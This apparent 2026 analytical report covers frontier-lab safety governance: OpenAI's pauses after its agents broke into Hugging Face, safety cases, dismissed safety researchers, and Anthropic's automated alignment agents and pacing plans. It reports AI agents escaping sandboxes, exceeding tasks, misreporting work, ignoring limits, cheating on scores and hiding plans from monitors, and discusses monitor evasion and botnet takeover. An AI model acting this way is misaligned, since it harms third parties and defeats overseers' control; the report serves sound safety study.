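| From July 20 | The container service for training, and frontier models running code or internet tools in research clusters | A review of each kind of work, with tighter controls |
| From August 7 | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | A move to an environment that met the rules |
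| Two weeks, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Until August 28 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence about the models' alignment and the safeguards |
| September 20 to October 1 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Repairs after a search for escape routes, and no internet access |
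| Announced September 28 | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled this version |

### Safety cases for training runs

On September 29, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding when reinforcement learning on a frontier model is safe enough to carry out. OpenAI said the documents supporting such a decision should ideally amount to a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan define safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies in safety-critical industries have long used them. An earlier paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), extended the idea to development, which includes training, and said developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

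OpenAI's guidelines are built on alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that, for alignment, agents and people would check the training data, and the programs that grade a model's work would penalise attempts to cheat. Those programs would not see the model's written reasoning, because grading it might teach the model to hide its intentions from the monitors that read it. Researchers would also measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and a run could not go ahead if the rate exceeded set limits. For containment, OpenAI would use saved copies of models from frontier training runs to attack its own sandboxes. For monitoring, it would keep records that agents could not alter and install an alarm that automatically pauses a run.

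An invented example shows how such a case might combine these parts. Suppose an agent tries to escape in one training episode out of 10,000, the sandbox fails against one attempt in 100, and the monitors miss one escape in 20. If these failures are independent, an undetected escape happens once in 20 million episodes, so a run of 10 million would produce an average of 0.5. But an agent clever enough to defeat the sandbox may also be good at hiding. If the monitors miss half of all escapes, the average rises to five. Whoever judges the case has to decide which miss rate is right, and the vulnerability that METR and Redwood found, which could have hidden hundreds of actions, is a reason to doubt the lower one. The episodes may not be independent of each other either, since in July one agent's discovery quickly became available to the rest.

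This kind of argument would move safety researchers' work earlier. OpenAI's expert testers had judged the GPT-4o update only after engineers had trained it. Researchers who make the case for a training run cannot test the final model before it exists, so they have to rely on previous runs, saved copies of the model, the training tasks and the containment. They would examine the data and the rewards while engineers could still change them easily. A strict requirement for safety cases would also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to start the run, much as Anthropic's October 2024 policy did.

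The September guidelines were not that strict. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The guidelines also did not cover use of a model by employees or customers. OpenAI went further on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), where it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Both reviews come after at least some training, so only the safety case could authorise a run in advance.

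Under the guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve a run. If all three have to agree, the head of safety has a veto. But the head of safety may not be independent. In July, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, and Jain, then the interim head of safety systems, reported to her. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Wired, quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and had bigger problems coordinating safety work than ever.

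According to the November post, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Mowshowitz would give the board and technical staff a formal role in approving runs, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. He thinks OpenAI would be far safer if it did everything on its list, but would still lack an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

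Outsiders began to examine some of the evidence in November. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and described this work as complementing its safety cases. Apollo's task resembles checking a safety case. A team of six has four months to assess whether training gave models any incentive to undermine their developers, whether strong tests can draw out such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this is still less than Altman promised in September, because the assessors get access suited to each project rather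 than an employee's general access.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's plans also depend on whether its staff will report what they find. On October 1, the company confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling "sensitive information outside established company procedures" (AFP, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, The Standard). They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

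Korbak said a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced by The Indian Express in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that he had been working on commitments by several companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring, and that the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups said he had removed sensitive details from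 documents before sharing them.

The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. It also warned that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied on October 9 that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything described in the letter. In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It declined to discuss the evidence, saying it usually keeps employment matters private.

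Outsiders cannot check either account. OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals, since safety researchers too can share confidential material improperly. But its refusal to give details leaves the remaining staff to guess what they may share. A researcher who is unsure whether talking to METR is part of the job or grounds for dismissal may avoid it. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI signed up METR as one of four assessors the following month.

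Another OpenAI insider, David Robinson, criticised the company's safety culture in an essay about his resignation. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left in 2026, though Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* cautions against reading too much into departures without evidence of the reasons.

### How far safety staff could stop the work

In July, OpenAI stopped only after its agents had harmed another company. The sighting in May and the outage on July 4 had each led to a short interruption at most. This was partly a failure of communication, since the people who could have stopped the tests did not know what their colleagues had seen.

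The August pause is harder to classify. The possible Critical rating came from OpenAI's own tests of a model that had not attacked anyone, and the framework already required safeguards during the development of such a model. This is an example of the veto view, with a condition set more than a year in advance. But the test result became public less than three weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and outsiders cannot tell whether the rating alone would have delayed the company's most important release of the year.

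The September pause is better evidence that OpenAI would stop without a public disaster, because its staff caught the breach early and reported only limited internet access. But the company was already under unusual scrutiny. According to The Insider's Russian-language report on the restart, news had emerged shortly before the pause that OpenAI agents gathering data from US government websites had exceeded their tasks. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. After months of such news, a second serious escape could have done the company far more harm than losing 11 days of training.

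OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it, and so before it could harm the public. The Wall Street Journal attributed the decision to concerns that researchers had raised in testing, which looks like a success for them. But a manager who held the service view might have made the same choice, because customers do not want an agent that misreports its work and ignores their limits. Altman described the decision on CNBC as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI also gave up less than it might appear, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and, the day after the news, the company launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update to a different model, at a fifth of Astra's price.

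OpenAI had also stopped work over a smaller problem earlier in the year. During limited use by employees, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's tests had not covered. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored some access. This suggests that staff could interrupt a project before outsiders knew about a problem. The pause was much less disruptive than stopping the company's main training runs, though, and the only public account comes from OpenAI.

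Much of the later record comes from OpenAI itself, including the length of the August pause, the work that continued during it, the 15-minute alert in September and the date of the October restart. Hugging Face itself disclosed the July attack, and METR and Redwood investigated how the agents behaved, so outsiders know considerably more about the accident than about the decisions that followed. OpenAI has publicly presented the pauses as decisions by the company as a whole. It has not published records showing who proposed each one, who objected, or whether safety staff ever asked for a longer one and were refused.

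The 30-minute rule lets on-call staff halt a dangerous run, but someone else can approve its restart. An emergency stop delays a run by hours or days, whereas refusing to authorise a major run could delay it by months, and the public record contains no example of safety staff refusing over the objections of research leaders. OpenAI has said that even the shorter stops were expensive. Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) that on November 30 the company cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for all leading developers to adopt common limits. Anthropic had made a similar argument in February when it dropped its promise to pause alone.

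## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team less than a year after the team set out to automate alignment research. In 2026 Anthropic published experiments in which AI agents did some alignment research. If one model can do both safety research and capability engineering, then engineers who build a better model also add to the labor available for safety research. Besides choosing whom to hire and how much compute to give them, the company now chooses which work to run the model on.

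In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy and other faults in language models with little human help. A month later, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents the problem from Superalignment's best-known paper: how to train a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, two human researchers recovered about 23% of the performance gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

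### Ten faults and the rules for repairing them

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested agents on ten faults that researchers already knew how to measure:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that an attacker has disguised |
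| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
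| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

The agents tried to repair small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters, working on one fault at a time. Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, searched the web, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code against the rules. If it approved, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result, which the other agents could read and build on.

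An agent could use any training method and make its own data, but it could not train the small model to copy Claude or another frontier model, use a larger model to generate data, or train on questions from the tests. It was told which benchmarks would count, but it was not shown their questions or told that Chen and colleagues were holding back a further benchmark for each fault.

Chen and colleagues scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the small model's original score and a perfect one. OpenAI's weak-to-strong researchers had used a similar measure. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. An agent therefore gained nothing by fixing two forms of a fault and ignoring the third. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 0% of the three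 gaps would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at college-level knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. This limited the alignment tax, but only for those three abilities and only for losses large enough to distinguish from random variation. The comparison also kept methods from scoring well just by starting from a more capable model, which is a common problem with safety benchmarks.

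The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the score on the benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly every case, to Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This is unsurprising, since Desai and colleagues found that safety tests of the same concept often disagree.

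The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the study's original title. A later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), removes the word "reliably". People had still decided what the benchmarks would measure, and the later version no longer describes them as an objective judge that replaces fallible humans.

### The comparison with 28 human researchers

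To see how experienced people would do, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had worked in the field for two and a half years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of those faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

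Anthropic illustrates the result with deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. The agents' figure averages their best results across several runs, while the humans' figure averages six people's proposals. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' results, and Claude's best method outperformed it by only 20%.

Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison, because the agents could see how a method scored and improve it, while the humans submitted one idea and could not revise it. The agents' score was also the highest of about 150 attempts, and picking the highest favours methods that scored well by chance. If 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the highest score would be about 58%.

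The agents were also much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each in model use, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours, although this leaves out the training chips and the work of preparing the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the tests, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

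The agents reached similar scores in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that didn't. But all of them had read the same survey of published work, so this doesn't show that they could do without human researchers. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a single published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They made this comparison only once, but it suggests that much of the agents' success came from earlier safety research, which the agents improved through fast trial and error.

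In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is the closest result to Superalignment's hope that a weaker system could help align its successor. But the agent was trying to improve results on the same ten-part audit used to measure the 65%, while ordinary alignment training has to prevent many other faults. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

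### When compute becomes staff

Superalignment's leaders had to recruit people and then ask managers for compute. With agents, compute also supplies much of the labour, so a manager who refuses a safety team's request for chips may be denying it the equivalent of 50 assistants that it could have added the same afternoon. Advocates of separation want a protected compute budget, which therefore matters more than before. They also want separate staff, but that separation means somewhat less when identical copies of a model can work for either group.

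A company can move AI agents from safety research back to capability engineering as quickly as it assigned them to safety. A human who specializes in AI deception may refuse to switch to making training runs cheaper, or may lack the skill. Copies of Claude can do either job, so an agent working on safety could have spent the same hours on capability. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at once in August on its most-used internal platform. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute that the company used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI ran.

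Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

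Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. A model may overrate the contributions of a model much like itself, or mistake a confident progress report for a finished task. The index also doesn't account for the value of the work. If Claude leads 26 tasks out of 100, its share of the progress could be far below 26% if those tasks are mostly routine, or above 26% if they include the most important experiments. The rise from under 1% is probably too large to be an artefact of the method, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way, but the exact level is uncertain.

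Outside evidence shows that AI is speeding up the company's work, but it doesn't confirm the 26%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration to AI use, with considerable uncertainty, and that people at Anthropic still used AI mostly as an assistant. In informal polls, employees thought the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

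METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on Anthropic's ratings alone. METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Whether safety research would keep pace

Wen and colleagues argue for automating alignment research because it has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If capability engineers use AI and safety researchers don't, safety will fall behind. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) therefore asks whether AI can speed up alignment research as much as it speeds up the development of new models. If it can, each advance in capability will increase the supply of safety labour. This prospect is the strongest support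 so far for the mutual-support view.

But speeding up both kinds of work equally is not enough if safety is already behind. Suppose researchers need four years to solve a problem that will become dangerous in three. If both kinds of work double in speed, solving the problem will take two years, but it will become dangerous in one and a half.

Capability work may also gain more from automation, because its results are often easier to score. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. An agent can try hundreds of changes to such a program and know within minutes which ones helped. Chen and colleagues' agents had nearly the same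 advantage, because each attempt took half an hour of training and ended with a score. Some alignment failures may appear only rarely, and only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempted fix would take much longer to test. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this reason.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference could become. Suppose agents can do 70% of capability work and 40% of safety work, in each case ten times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their old speed. Capability work would then go 2.7 times as fast as before, and safety work 1.6 times. Even infinitely fast agents would not bring safety work above 1.7 times its old speed, because people would still be doing the other 60%. For safety work to keep pace, a company would have to give it a larger share of its agents and people, or find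 ways to automate more of it.

### Open-ended research with the same model

How much more alignment research AI can do depends on how well it handles research that has no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with Opus 4.8, the model that had beaten the human proposals in Chen and colleagues' study. They gave each agent the research question from one of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for chips. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. One question, from a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, concerned the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, a topic close to alignment. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike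 what it was built to handle.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing faulty chip servers and running hundreds of experiments. They had begun with ideas similar to the authors' own, but abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small, weak tests. In the persona project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

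AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to rethink the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive claims when the results went against them, which is a useful habit in a safety researcher, but they were poor at deciding what to do next.

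Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and might have preferred their own approaches. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced nearly all the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. METR's later work at Anthropic looked at real projects, and suggests that the limits remained in October but may not last. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic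 using AI to speed up its own development?*

Anthropic expects models' research judgement to improve as their other skills have. It studied 129 coding sessions in which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when people did badly, so these figures show improvement between models but not that the models have better judgement than its staff.

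The company also argues that AI could advance quickly even without good judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, the weakness that Kirgis and colleagues found will barely slow capability engineering, but it could slow safety research much more, since researchers still don't know how to recognise success on some of their main problems, such as supervising a system that knows more than they do.

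### Checking the agents' work

A company that relies on agents for safety research also has to know when they are wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could go wrong even if no agent intends harm. The agents might produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The company would then deploy a dangerous model with more confidence than if it had done no research.

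An abstract published by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives several reasons why this is more likely with agents than with human researchers. Training an agent to satisfy reviewers removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves those they miss. An agent's mistakes may not resemble human ones, and people may be unable to follow its arguments. Copies of one model also share their weights and training, so they may make the same mistake. If ten copies check a result and all have the same blind spot, the company learns little more than it would from one.

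Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by choosing faults with established tests, but they still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or hid a forbidden plan from the monitor. The faults that the agents had to repair in other models included reward hacking and deception.

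Chen and colleagues did not report any method produced by cheating as a success. But the 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitors detected, and both the monitors and the agents were copies of Opus 4.8. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitors found most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but acknowledges that this may not be true of later models. Tom's Hardware quotes the company's warning that models building their successors could lead to misalignment "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them."

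People can provide a more independent check, but they are slow. One person spending an hour on each of the 1,601 methods would need 40 working weeks. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in its engineering too, and a company under pressure could respond by reviewing less. A missed error in capability work will often show up later as a failed run or a poor score, while an error in a safety method may show up only when the model does harm.

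Chen and colleagues propose using agents to improve the checks as well, for example by having them design better ways to catch sabotage or turn a few examples of a new fault into a realistic test. They also suggest training a model on the records of earlier generations to predict which faults the next one will have. For now, their agents can work only on faults that somebody has already noticed and found a way to measure.

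## Moving compute and staff from capability work to safety in late 2026

Now that agents can do some safety research, a company can expand that research by moving compute as well as people. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much compute its safety work received. Two months later it announced that it had delayed its next training run and was moving more engineers to safety projects. Outside researchers asked how auditors could check a larger shift across the industry, and whether the compute should come from capability research or from serving customers.

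### What Anthropic's 6% counts

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the companies divide their compute. As a first example, Anthropic reported its own figures, including that safety work used roughly 6% of its research and development compute in a sample week. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dates that week to July 13 to 20.

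Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic called the figure conservative, because it classed compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. This rule matters a great deal because so many methods in the field advance both. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for research. Three go to projects that help only safety, three to projects that help safety a lot and capability a little, six to projects that help both equally, and 88 to projects that help only capability. Under Anthropic's rule, safety's share would presumably be 6%. Counting every project with a safety benefit would make it 12%, and counting only projects with no capability benefit would make it 3%.

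The 6% is also a share of research compute only, which excludes the chips that serve customers. If research used 70% of a company's chips, 6% of that would be about 4% of the total. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for a fifth of all the compute it had secured, so the two percentages can't be compared directly.

The figure doesn't count staff. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes Anthropic's caution that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. Someone who reads transcripts all week or checks an argument for a safety case uses little compute, so a company could double its safety staff and barely change the percentage. A single week's figure can also mislead, since one large capability experiment would lower the safety share while it ran.

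Anthropic put the safety share of research carried out by AI at about 12%. (EconoTimes reads this number as AI's share of all research compute, but Reuters and Business Today both read it as the safety share.) If AI's work used a quarter of the research compute, it would account for three of the six percentage points in the overall safety share, and safety would make up only 4% of the remaining work. The higher share in AI's work is mild evidence against the fear that companies will give their agents almost nothing but capability work, but it may only mean that people still launch the largest training experiments themselves.

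### Amodei's case for slowing down

Five days before Anthropic released these figures, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that spending more on safety would not be enough. He wrote that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He thought a more capable swarm that was as badly aligned could have done catastrophic damage, and that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

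Amodei did not support a slowdown in 2023, when a well-known open letter asked for one. He asked what anyone would do with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. By 2026 he regarded current models as "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment.

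Anthropic had long argued that safety researchers need frontier models. In his essay, Amodei accepts that premise but draws a different conclusion, because researchers now have models worth studying and too little time to study them. Some alignment researchers had told Scott Alexander the same thing three years earlier. Amodei would answer that they said it too early, and the experiments of 2026 partly support him. Agents can now cheat, hide their plans and attack computers without being trained to, so researchers depend less on faults they create themselves.

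His plan asked companies to admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do. It also asked democratic governments and their companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and it asked the United States to seek an understanding with China. He did not propose to stop training. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

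### What Anthropic changed by November 30

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams responsible for pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). It was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders.

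Moving engineers to safety work takes them away from capability work, so it has a different effect from hiring safety researchers. A company with 500 capability engineers and 100 safety researchers could double its safety group by hiring 100 more researchers, which would leave capability work at full speed. If it moved 100 engineers across instead, the safety group would still double, but capability work would lose a fifth of its people. The engineers would need time to learn the new work, though perhaps not much, since the two jobs need similar skills.

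Much of the new work is security. Anthropic built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and began replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. These steps improve safety by making models harder to steal. They also protect the company's most valuable property, so a manager who held the service view would want them too. Other changes bear more directly on alignment. Anthropic is improving its training data and the simulated tasks it uses for reinforcement learning, and before adopting a major new algorithm, it plans to check whether people could still monitor a model.

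According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks very substantial in a race whose American leaders are usually only a few months apart. METR's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani), from the same month, reported that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. At double speed, a company that stopped all capability work for six weeks would still make 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace in a 52-week year. Anthropic stopped much less than that, and the delay does not by itself move chips to safety work. Chips that would have started pre-training in November could instead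 serve customers or run experiments on existing models.

The delay did cost the company something. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and put off the full internal use of one. Scripps News quotes Amodei on "costly delays", less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Investors had valued the company at $2 trillion on the first day and at about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. The shares rose about 8% in early trading on the morning of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have reacted badly to it, though one morning's price is poor evidence of how they viewed a six-week delay.

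### The 14-day wait

Under Anthropic's other new rule, nobody may use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after its training ends. Amodei compared such a wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Without a wait, a company could set each new model to work on its successor as soon as training ended, before anyone had studied it. He wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

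How much a company is slowed by waiting to use each new model depends on how often it trains one and how much each one helps. Suppose a company finishes a frontier model every 90 days, and each makes capability research 30% faster than the last. If staff use the new model from the first day, they do as much research in 90 days as they would have done in 117 with the previous model. A 14-day wait reduces the 117 days to 113, a loss of about 4%. A 60-day wait reduces it to 99, a loss of 15%, and a 90-day wait reduces it to 90, a loss of 23%.

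The wait may do more good by giving people time to look for faults. Settling the worry about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 took almost a week, so a two-week wait would have been enough. OpenAI, however, took at least seven weeks from the first sighting of its agents' message board to discover that the agents had broken into Hugging Face. If someone was looking for faults throughout, a wait of 60 to 90 days would cover a gap like that.

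Safety work is exempt from the two-week wait. Staff can use a new model for security, alignment and safety as soon as Anthropic has cleared it for internal use, so for a short time safety researchers may have a better model than capability engineers. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, so two weeks would allow seven full-length attempts in succession. The exemption could also become a loophole, because better reinforcement learning tasks may make a model both more honest and more capable. If staff can use the new model to design those tasks during the wait, some capability research will continue under the name of alignment.

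Critics doubted that one company's restraint would achieve much. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, a Reuters report, took the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, adds that each week a company holds back lets rivals win over its customers, investors and researchers. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

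Amodei accepts much of this, which is why he wants legislation. Under his proposal, a regulator could block a company from releasing a model, or from training it or using it internally, if the risk was unacceptable. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold this power. He also thought that rules written for companies with large legal teams would protect those companies from newcomers. Mowshowitz, by contrast, supports the proposals but can't see how a law would define a risk assessment that a reluctant company could not game.

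It is also unclear whether anyone outside Anthropic could hold the company to the 14-day wait. The wait restricts internal use of models. In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nathan Calvin says Anthropic's compliance framework for California's AI safety law contains no binding provisions about models in internal use.

### Dean and Larsen's plan to cap capability compute

A waiting period controls what one model does for a few weeks. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research at any time, and having auditors check. In the paper's illustration, a company without such a limit uses 66% of its compute for capability research, and one that is pacing itself uses 20%.

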